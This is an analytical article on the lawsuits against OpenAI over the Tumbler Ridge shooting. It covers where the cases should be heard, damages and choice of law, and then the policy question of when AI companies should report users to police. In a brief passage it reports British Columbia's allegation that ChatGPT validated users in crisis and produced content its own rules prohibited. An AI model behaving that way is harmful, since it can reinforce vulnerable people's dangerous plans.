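They can still win. In *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000), young baseball players from the Dominican Republic alleged that a scout for the San Francisco Giants had sexually abused them. A judge in the same district as Corley dismissed the case in favour of the Dominican courts. The federal appeals court for California reversed the dismissal, saying judges should use the doctrine sparingly and plaintiffs do not have to pick the best possible court.

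### What the plaintiffs could recover in British Columbia

John Rice openly says the choice of California is largely about money. He told Mach that the damages available in British Columbia are "massively dwarfed" by those in California.

| Loss | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a child | Mostly the parents' financial losses, which are usually small | Financial losses, plus the loss of the child's love and companionship |
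| Death of a working adult | Mostly the financial support the family has lost | Financial support, plus love and companionship |
| A survivor's pain and suffering | About C$475,000 at most | No cap outside medical malpractice |
| A survivor's future care and lost earnings | No fixed cap | No fixed cap |
| Punitive damages | Small by American standards | No fixed cap, but the US Constitution limits them |

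British Columbia's Family Compensation Act is meant to leave relatives no worse off financially after a death. Rice told Mach that parents whose child earned nothing would get "almost nothing" under it. His firm also said in a statement quoted by CKPG Today that the murdered children's estates cannot sue OpenAI for damages in the province. The rules are less harsh for Mark Stacey, whose wife had a job, because he could presumably claim for the support she would have provided.

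The cap on pain and suffering damages comes from three Supreme Court of Canada decisions in 1978, all about young people with severe injuries. The court set it at C$100,000, and Mach reports that inflation had raised it to roughly C$475,000 by July 2026. Gebala could receive more than that in British Columbia because the cap doesn't apply to the cost of her care or the earnings she will lose, which could come to many millions of dollars for a 12-year-old with a permanent brain injury.

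Even so, she could not get anything close to what her lawyers want. Jay Edelson used her case as an example when he said "we'll certainly be asking for more than a billion dollars", CKPG Today reported. It is unclear whether he meant US$1 billion for her alone or for all the families. Rice told Mach that even ten times what he considers the largest punitive award in Canadian history would be only C$15 million. That is about a thousandth of one per cent of the US$852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March, so his view that it would not deter the company seems right.

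However, the difference in damages may matter much less to Corley than to the plaintiffs. In *Piper*, the Supreme Court said that a judge should not ordinarily give substantial weight to the law being less generous elsewhere, unless the remedy there is so poor that it is "no remedy at all".

The bereaved parents have the best chance of meeting that exception. In their filing of 5 November, the individual plaintiffs argued that British Columbia's rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs, McIntyre reported. But *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001) shows that even a small remedy may be enough. After a plane crash in New Zealand, passengers and relatives sued the makers of the plane and its warning system in Arizona. They could not have brought the same claims in New Zealand, where a state compensation scheme largely replaces personal injury lawsuits. The federal appeals court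 that covers Arizona and California still found New Zealand an adequate alternative, because the scheme had compensated them.

The parents could answer that they have no comparable scheme to fall back on, and that a few thousand dollars for a funeral is hardly compensation for a child's death. This argument doesn't help Gebala, who could recover a substantial sum in either place, and it does little for the teachers and students suing over their own psychological injuries. Because the cases are separate, Corley could in theory keep some and dismiss others, but then two courts would have to hear much the same evidence.

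British Columbia is an adequate forum only if its courts also have jurisdiction over OpenAI and Altman. It is unclear whether both have agreed to this. Before dismissing a case, judges often require defendants to accept the other court's jurisdiction and to promise not to argue that the plaintiffs sued too late. Adults in British Columbia normally have two years to sue, so most of these plaintiffs would have until February 2028.

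### Where the witnesses and records are

| Factor | In favour of British Columbia | In favour of California |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Police, health workers, school staff and survivors | Most of the people who reviewed the account |
| Records | Police, medical and gun records | Chat logs and OpenAI's internal messages |
| Compelling testimony | A California court cannot summon people from Canada | A British Columbia court cannot summon former OpenAI staff from California |
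| Collecting damages | A Canadian judgment would probably need enforcing in California | OpenAI has its headquarters there |
| Local interest | The deaths, and questions about policing, guns and schools | The conduct of a company based in the state |
| Burden on the courts | The province's own courts would hear a local tragedy | Jurors would hear 41 cases about an attack in another country |

On the private factors, OpenAI argued that the victims, police, mental health workers and school officials are in British Columbia, along with much of the evidence on causation. According to MLex, OpenAI said a California court's subpoenas, which order people to testify or hand over documents, cannot reach this evidence. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who helped review the shooter's account was in California.

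Both sides are probably right about the witnesses. Those in California matter most for establishing what OpenAI knew and who refused to call the RCMP, while those in British Columbia matter most for establishing whether a call would have prevented the attack. Judges are supposed to consider the witnesses' importance, so OpenAI can't win just by listing more witnesses in Canada than the plaintiffs can in California.

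*Lueck* also helps OpenAI here. The judges noted that the American companies controlled the evidence in the United States and could take it to New Zealand, but that an American court could not force New Zealanders to hand over all of their evidence. Similarly, OpenAI could send its chat logs and employees to Vancouver, but Corley could not order an RCMP officer to come to San Francisco.

The imbalance is smaller than that comparison suggests. Corley could ask a Canadian court to take an officer's testimony, and Canadian judges usually agree to such requests, though it takes time. Many of the survivors and school staff are plaintiffs, so they will have to give evidence wherever the cases are heard. OpenAI also doesn't control some of the people in California, such as investigators who have since left the company. A US law allows American judges to order people to testify for use in a foreign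 case, but this would also take an extra step.

The plaintiffs also have reason to prefer American procedure because it would let them question more people before trial. In British Columbia, they could normally question one representative of OpenAI, for up to seven hours. US federal rules normally allow up to ten interviews under oath, of up to seven hours each, and the plaintiffs could choose ordinary employees as well as executives. That is a big advantage because they do not yet know who made the decision they are suing over. Judges rarely find a foreign court inadequate because of such differences, but they may consider them when weighing access to evidence.

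*Piper* also supports OpenAI on a practical point. The American manufacturers in that case wanted to blame the pilot and the companies that owned and operated the plane, but could not bring them into the American lawsuit. OpenAI may similarly want to make the RCMP pay part of any damages. It could probably try that in British Columbia, but the Canadian government is likely to be immune from such a claim in California. That immunity would hurt OpenAI less if California law governs, because a jury could still assign the RCMP a share of the fault for the plaintiffs' emotional harm.

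### The province's suit

On the public factors, OpenAI argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's institutions. In one of its September motions, quoted by Weichel, the company said the province's interest in finding out what happened "far outweighs" any general interest California has in regulating the companies based there. OpenAI also argued that the lawsuits would overlap with Canada's inquiries, according to MLex.

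On 21 September, British Columbia undercut this argument by announcing that it had also sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Weichel reported that the attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province sued there because OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

The province's central claim is negligence. Like the other plaintiffs, it alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to call the police. It says in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province also alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and said it protected minors and the public, but that the protections were "inadequate and unenforced". According to the province, ChatGPT had a record of validating users in crisis and producing content that OpenAI's own rules prohibited. These allegations could support claims that OpenAI misled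 people about safety and claims over ChatGPT's design, but it is unclear which legal claims the province has made besides negligence.

CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026) reported in July that the province's lawyer described the aim of its lawsuit as recovering hard costs, including a new high school, separately from the victims' damages. Work to demolish the old school began over the summer. Officials have said any proceeds will support the community, including the new building.

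How much the province wants is also unclear. CKOM reported in a headline that the federal and British Columbia governments would pay $200 million for the new school and a health centre. The province's share of the school's cost must be less than that, and OpenAI could object to repaying any part the federal government covers.

When the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it had hired lawyers, it compared the planned action to its cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies. The comparison does not fully support its choice of court. The province brought its main tobacco and opioid cases at home, even though many of the defendants were foreign, so OpenAI can argue that the province could do the same in this case. British Columbia also passed special laws to make those cases easier to win, and it has no such law for AI companies.

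Still, OpenAI's claim that British Columbia's public interest requires a trial there is awkward because the province's government disagrees. The province has also backed the other plaintiffs' choice. The Winnipeg Free Press reported that Premier David Eby blamed the September suits on the failure of mediation and said they had his government's full support. Sharma also endorsed them in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026).

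The province's view does not bind Corley. The province is now a plaintiff with its own financial reasons for preferring California. Like the families, it is also a foreign plaintiff, so its choice gets less weight. But its suit weakens OpenAI's argument about evidence. The court can order the province, as a party, to produce relevant documents it controls and to provide officials for questioning, which should help with records about schools and health services. The province can't do the same for the RCMP's documents and officers, because the RCMP is a federal force.

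Suing in California could expose the province to counterclaims. Foreign governments are usually immune from lawsuits in American courts, but one that sues there generally loses its immunity from counterclaims about the same events. OpenAI could therefore try to counterclaim over the province's part in what went wrong, for example in Van Rootselaar's mental health care.

The weight California's interest deserves is less clear. In *Piper*, the Supreme Court thought that trying one more case in America would add little to the pressure on manufacturers to make safe products. The federal appeals court for California gave the local interest more weight in *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), in which Achuar people from the Peruvian Amazon sued a Los Angeles oil company over pollution. It overturned a decision to send the case to Peru and recognised that California has a significant interest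 in providing a court for people harmed by its own companies. However, one of the plaintiffs was a California environmental group, so the court gave their choice of court more weight than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can expect for theirs.

The alleged wrong is closely tied to California. The plaintiffs allege that a few people at OpenAI, a San Francisco company, read a user's messages and decided not to call the police. A jury could decide whether that was careless without judging British Columbia's gun laws, but it may have to judge them to decide whether a call would have prevented the attack.

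### The school district's suit

The local school district has also sued OpenAI. If the total of 41 cases includes both the district's and the province's, they are two of the four filed after the thirty in September. McIntyre's report names the district as a plaintiff but does not specify what losses it claims.

The school district may have a stronger position than the province in one respect. Districts in British Columbia normally own their school buildings, so it could claim for property damage, which the law treats more favourably than purely financial loss. OpenAI could answer that bullets did not make the school unusable, and that officials chose to replace it because of what had happened there. The district could also claim for costs such as counselling and replacing staff who cannot return to work, though courts might well treat these as purely financial losses.

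The district matters to the argument about where the cases belong mainly as a source of evidence. OpenAI named school officials among the people beyond the reach of a California court. Now that the district is suing in California, OpenAI should find it easier to get their records and question them.

### OpenAI's opposite argument in Ontario

In another Canadian dispute, news publishers including The Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario, alleging that it had used their articles to train ChatGPT without permission. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the United States. An Ontario judge disagreed, and on 13 November the province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

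OpenAI's two positions may be consistent, even though it opposed the plaintiffs' choice of court both times. The best court depends on the facts, and a copyright case about training an AI model needs very different witnesses from a case about a shooting. American courts sometimes stop a party from contradicting an argument it made earlier, but usually only if the earlier argument succeeded, and OpenAI lost in Ontario.

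The Ontario ruling may even help OpenAI a little, because it shows that a Canadian court can take a case against the company over its objection. That makes it harder for the plaintiffs to argue that no court in Canada would have jurisdiction over OpenAI. The ruling does not settle whether British Columbia's courts would have jurisdiction over Altman personally.

### Which law would apply

Keeping the cases in California would not guarantee the plaintiffs damages under California law. Corley could keep them and still apply British Columbia law to some or all of the issues. If the cases moved to British Columbia, its courts would very probably apply their own law, because Canadian courts generally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and the victims were injured in the province.

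A federal judge in California follows the state's method for choosing between laws. The judge checks whether the laws differ on a particular issue and, if so, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law. If both do, the judge applies the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were ignored.

*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) is a useful precedent for the families. A man from Mexico died in a car crash in California, and his widow and children sued. Mexican law would have limited their damages to about US$2,000, but the California Supreme Court applied California law. It reasoned that Mexico's limit existed to protect Mexican defendants, that the case had none, and that Mexico had no interest in denying compensation to its own residents. The Tumbler Ridge families can argue that British Columbia has no such interest either, especially now that its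 government is supporting them.

But the fatal crash in *Hurtado* happened in California, and OpenAI can cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man who had encountered asbestos at an Oklahoma oil refinery later moved to California, became ill and sued the New York company that had made a boiler for the refinery. Oklahoma law barred his claim as too late. The California Supreme Court applied that law, holding that Oklahoma's interest in limiting businesses' liability extended to out-of-state companies doing business there. OpenAI could argue that British Columbia's limits on damages likewise protect any company that serves customers in the province.

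The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on punitive damages, which are meant to punish conduct, because the alleged decision not to call the police happened in California. OpenAI has a stronger argument on compensation for injuries that people suffered in British Columbia. California judges can choose the law issue by issue, so Corley could apply California law to punitive damages and British Columbia law to compensation.

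British Columbia may not want California law to govern every issue either. Its Health Care Costs Recovery Act lets the province claim the cost of treating injured people from whoever wrongfully injured them. If the Act applied, the province would have a clearer way to recover its medical spending than under California's negligence rules.

### Where the motions stand

Where the cases belong was still undecided when McIntyre reported on 19 November that OpenAI had filed its motion arguing that it had no duty to warn. She called the motion the company's latest attempt to stop the cases being heard in California. That could mislead readers, because if OpenAI won on duty, the claims that depend on a duty would fail rather than move to Canada. Discussing California's rules on psychotherapists in the motion does not commit OpenAI to California law, because defendants can argue that they would win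 even if the judge rejected their other arguments.

It is unclear when Corley will rule on the choice of court. She can do so before considering whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, and if she dismisses the cases in favor of British Columbia, she will not need to decide that question. The plaintiffs could then appeal immediately. If she keeps the cases, OpenAI would ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment to appeal, unless Corley and the appeals court agreed to an earlier appeal. The plaintiffs' lawyers told Global News in April that they expected jury trials in 2027, which now looks optimistic if there is an appeal over the choice of court.

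## When an AI company should report a user to the police

OpenAI still decides for itself when to report a user to the police, as it did in June 2025. It has loosened its criteria and says it would now report Van Rootselaar's first account. A Canadian government bill would have a new regulator advise companies on when to call the RCMP, but Parliament has not passed it. Critics of OpenAI and defenders of privacy disagree about whether the law should make reporting compulsory.

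### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, describes how a case now reaches the police. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, a fuller investigation assesses the risk using "structured criteria". Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI says it notifies the police.

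This threshold is similar to the old one but broader. The policy OpenAI published in August 2025 covered only serious physical harm and said the company "may refer" such cases. The April post covers any harm to others and says OpenAI does notify the police.

As O'Leary had told Solomon, a case no longer needs a stated target, method or date. If there is no date, reviewers presumably look for other signs, such as that the user has just bought ammunition and is writing goodbye letters. The post does not list the criteria, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the threshold has moved.

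O'Leary was referring to the account OpenAI banned in June 2025 when she told the Canadian government that the company would now report the shooter. She made no such claim about the shooter's second account. A looser reporting threshold would have helped with that account only if OpenAI's software had flagged it and a reviewer had read it.

| Change | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
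| Looser referral criteria | OpenAI was using them by February, but Global News could not get it to say when they took effect |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | O'Leary promised them in February, and it is unclear how often OpenAI has used them |
| Better detection of banned users who return | O'Leary promised this too, and it is unclear how many such users OpenAI now catches |
| A review of cases flagged under the old rule | The federal AI minister announced it, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm it |
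| A public count of referrals | OpenAI has given one total and promised a report in early 2027 |

After speaking to Altman in March, Evan Solomon said OpenAI would review cases it had already flagged and tell the RCMP about any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. If OpenAI has not done the review, the police may still not know about people the company banned under the old rule but would report today.

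Keeping banned users out is difficult because anyone can get another email address. According to the April post, OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones. Asking everyone for identification would probably work better, but hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over documents so that OpenAI could exclude a small number.

British Columbia's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to deliver the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The article's subheading says the suit "reveals" this failure, but the suit only alleges it. The claim is also too broad if it means that OpenAI changed nothing, since the company has at least rewritten its public policy and begun counting its referrals.

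### The referrals OpenAI has counted

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria have led to more reports.

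OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was conditionally released on 13 August.

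Those dates put his arrest in June, so his case can't be one of the 200. It also isn't yet a clear success. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the missing replies could show that he was writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting with one on the second half of 2026. It has not committed to including referral counts by country. In the October post, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on hurting another person, and would give teenagers less practical information about weapons. The limit for teenagers might not have applied to Van Rootselaar's messages about a gun accessory, because she had turned 18 the month before the earliest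 of them with a publicly known date. It could still have applied if OpenAI's system had mistaken her for a minor.

### How Canadian authorities responded

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that he was disappointed after the meeting because the company had presented no substantial new safety measures. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser told reporters that if changes did not come very quickly, "the government's going to be making changes".

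O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. Solomon still wanted more clarity about her commitments and did not rule out legislation, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge*. Premier Eby, who had already asked for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, called the changes "cold comfort" to the people affected, The Logic reported.

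The ministers quickly got voluntary promises from OpenAI, but they could not easily check them. In April Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute, a federal research body, had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. The protocols should show what OpenAI tells its reviewers to do. To find out whether the reviewers follow them, the institute would need to see some of their decisions, including cases they chose not to refer. It is unclear whether the institute has seen any of these decisions or finished its report.

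British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has ordered an inquest, a public hearing at which a jury of five to seven people examines how someone died. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* says the inquest will cover the role of AI, how Van Rootselaar got the guns and whether people in remote areas can get mental health care. Baidwan does not have to wait for the police to finish investigating. The jury can recommend changes but can't find anyone legally responsible or require OpenAI to act. It may struggle to hear from the people who made the decision in June 2025, since a Canadian coroner has little power to summon witnesses from California.

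Besides money, the province's lawsuit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to handle violent conversations differently, according to Jung Ho-sun (2026), a South Korean lawyer writing for the news site iNews24. If the province won that order, a judge in San Francisco could decide when OpenAI has to call the police in Canada. That would be a strange way to make Canadian policy, but Canada has no clear law on the question.

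### Bill C-34

The federal government has proposed *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which ministers call the Safe Social Media Act. The bill had its first reading on 10 June. It would require companies that run AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, Global News reported. It would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

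The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the commission would issue guidelines about when services should notify the RCMP of signs that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. Guidelines normally advise companies rather than bind them, so this seems to fall short of the rule Eby asked for, although the commission might treat a company that ignored them as having failed in its broader duty. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the bill could not come soon enough but was less than the province had wanted.

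Most of the argument over the bill has been about other things, particularly a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that restricting access doesn't settle what AI companies should do when they detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI's software flagged her, so even a ban that covered chatbots would not have applied to her then.

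As of 5 December, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that child safety experts had urged MPs to pass it quickly. The bill will probably pass the House, where the governing Liberals have a majority, but the Senate also has to approve it.

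Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules or guidance (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Even if the bill became law in the spring of 2027, companies might have no official guidance on calling the RCMP until 2028.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

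Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, thinks the Tumbler Ridge case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He told NPR that the only people examining the companies' safety systems are "the same people who make money from it", and that nobody has set up an independent authority with real power over them.

Marple is right about the conflict of interest, but it doesn't always discourage reporting. A company may avoid calling the police because customers dislike being watched. Once it faces dozens of lawsuits over a user it didn't report, it has a strong reason to report too many people. An independent authority could look for both mistakes without making reports compulsory, for example by auditing a sample of the cases a company referred to the police and the cases it dropped.

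Privacy advocates worry about how compulsory reporting would affect everyone else. *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) introduces a podcast interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal. The host describes automatic reporting as "more complicated than it sounds" and asks her why giving up privacy for safety might be a bad trade. In 2023, Whittaker said Signal would leave the United Kingdom rather than weaken its encryption.

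A practical problem with automatic reporting is that software can't reliably tell a plan from a story, a joke or an outburst. OpenAI acknowledged in its April post that automated systems may miss intent or nuance, and gave this as a reason for human review. A law that made companies report every conversation their software flagged would take the decision away from human reviewers.

But the comparison with Signal is limited, because Signal can't read its users' messages. The podcast's host concedes that there is almost certainly illegal activity on Signal that nobody there knows about. OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's chats, so keeping quiet about them did little for her privacy. Canada's federal privacy law also already allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

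The stronger privacy argument is Volokh's point about negligence lawsuits, that legal risk pushes companies into more surveillance. An opinion article in the Epoch Times applies it to Bill C-34, warning that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would lead AI companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The article opposes the bill, but its reasoning is sound if companies face large fines for missing an attacker and no penalty for reporting a harmless person. Parliament could reduce the problem by also penalising careless reports.

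A heavy-handed law might also drive dangerous people to AI models that they can already download and run on a home computer, where no company sees the conversation. Many would-be attackers would not bother, just as many people still discuss crimes by ordinary text message, but the most careful might.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that the better response to Tumbler Ridge is for AI companies to be more open about what they do. Openness would let the public see a bad threshold for reporting users before someone died because of it. It would not necessarily have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI could have published its full rule and still decided that this user did not meet it.

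Jung suggests that a company should agree in advance on who decides whether to report a user and how they should weigh the details of a threat, the target and the timing. It should then keep a record of the reasons and approvals that nobody can alter later. This could work with or without a reporting law. If OpenAI has such a record for Van Rootselaar's account, it could settle much of the argument about Chris Lehane.

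The constitutional limits in Canada are also uncertain. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. A state-ordered search of a user's chats would be easier to challenge in court than a company's decision to volunteer them.

### How many reports would concern a real attacker

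Even careful reviewers would report many people who were never going to hurt anyone, because real attackers are very rare. The only published figure on which to base an estimate is OpenAI's total of just over 200 referrals in three months.

Suppose OpenAI's software flagged 10,000 users for possible violence in those three months, and 20 of them would have attacked someone if nobody had stepped in. Suppose also that reviewers reported 60% of those 20 (the detection rate) and 2% of everyone else (the false-alarm rate). All four numbers are assumptions, but they produce a total close to the published one.

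The reviewers would have reported 12 of the 20 attackers and 2% of the other 9,980 people, or about 200. Only 12 of these roughly 212 reports, about one in 18, would concern a real attacker, because there were so many more harmless users than attackers.

Now suppose OpenAI lowered its threshold, so that reviewers reported 90% of attackers but also 10% of everyone else. These rates are assumptions too.

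| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Attackers missed | 8 | 2 |
| Other people reported, out of 9,980 | About 200 | 998 |
| Total reports | About 212 | 1,016 |
| Reports that concern a real attacker | About 1 in 18 | About 1 in 56 |

At the lower threshold, the company reports six more attackers and about 800 more people who would have harmed nobody, or roughly 133 for each extra attacker. A report doesn't guarantee that the police will stop the attack. If they always did, there would be about 133 unnecessary police visits for each attack prevented, which plenty of people would accept to prevent a school shooting. If they succeeded half the time, there would be about 266.

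The result depends heavily on how many attackers there are. If only two of the 10,000 flagged users were planning an attack, the higher threshold would catch about one of them and still produce 200 false alarms. Better judgement would help more than moving the threshold. If reviewers still caught 60% of the 20 attackers but reported only 0.2% of the other flagged users, more than a third of their reports would concern someone who was going to attack.

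The example also counts every report about a non-attacker as a false alarm, which is a little unfair. Some of those people may be stalking someone or badly need help, so a police visit could still do some good.

### What the extra reports would cost

If we also assume that the police would spend ten hours looking into each report, the 212 reports would keep about four officers busy full-time for three months, and the 1,016 reports would keep about 21 busy. Neither number is large when spread across the world's police forces, so police capacity is a weak objection to one company modestly lowering its reporting threshold.

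The volume of reports is a better objection to automatic reporting. Police would need about 200 officers to handle all 10,000 flagged cases, and the true number of flagged users could be many times higher. Other AI companies would also send reports. The greatest danger would be losing an urgent warning among thousands of useless ones. The FBI lost track of a tip about the Parkland gunman even without the added volume of chatbot reports.

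People who are reported can lose much more than a few hours. In 2021 Google's software flagged photos that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's groin for a doctor, and the company reported him for child abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but he lost his account, along with years of emails and photos, The New York Times reported in 2022. A police visit can also be fatal. In 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman, during a wellness check.

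Fear of being reported could also stop people who need to talk from doing so. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts about hurting their own children, which horrify them and which they very rarely act on. A parent with such thoughts might ask a chatbot for help before daring to tell a doctor, but not if the company might report them to the police.

A specialist body between the companies and the police could reduce these problems. The United States already has one for child sexual abuse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page, roughly 300 times its rate of referrals over violence. According to an earlier OpenAI child safety report, the center reviews reports before passing them to the police, and several reports can concern the same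 user.

Canada has considered something similar. CIPPIC says Solomon's discussions with Altman reportedly centred on having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, these experts could have access to local police records. Their job would still be harder than the American center's, because a violent chat is only a clue to what someone might do, while an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime.

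Sometimes a company could tell a relative instead of the police, and a parent can lock up a gun faster than a court can. OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025, and its staff may now alert a parent if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. Van Rootselaar had already turned 18 by then, so the controls came too late to alert her mother. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, but someone planning a massacre is unlikely to name one.
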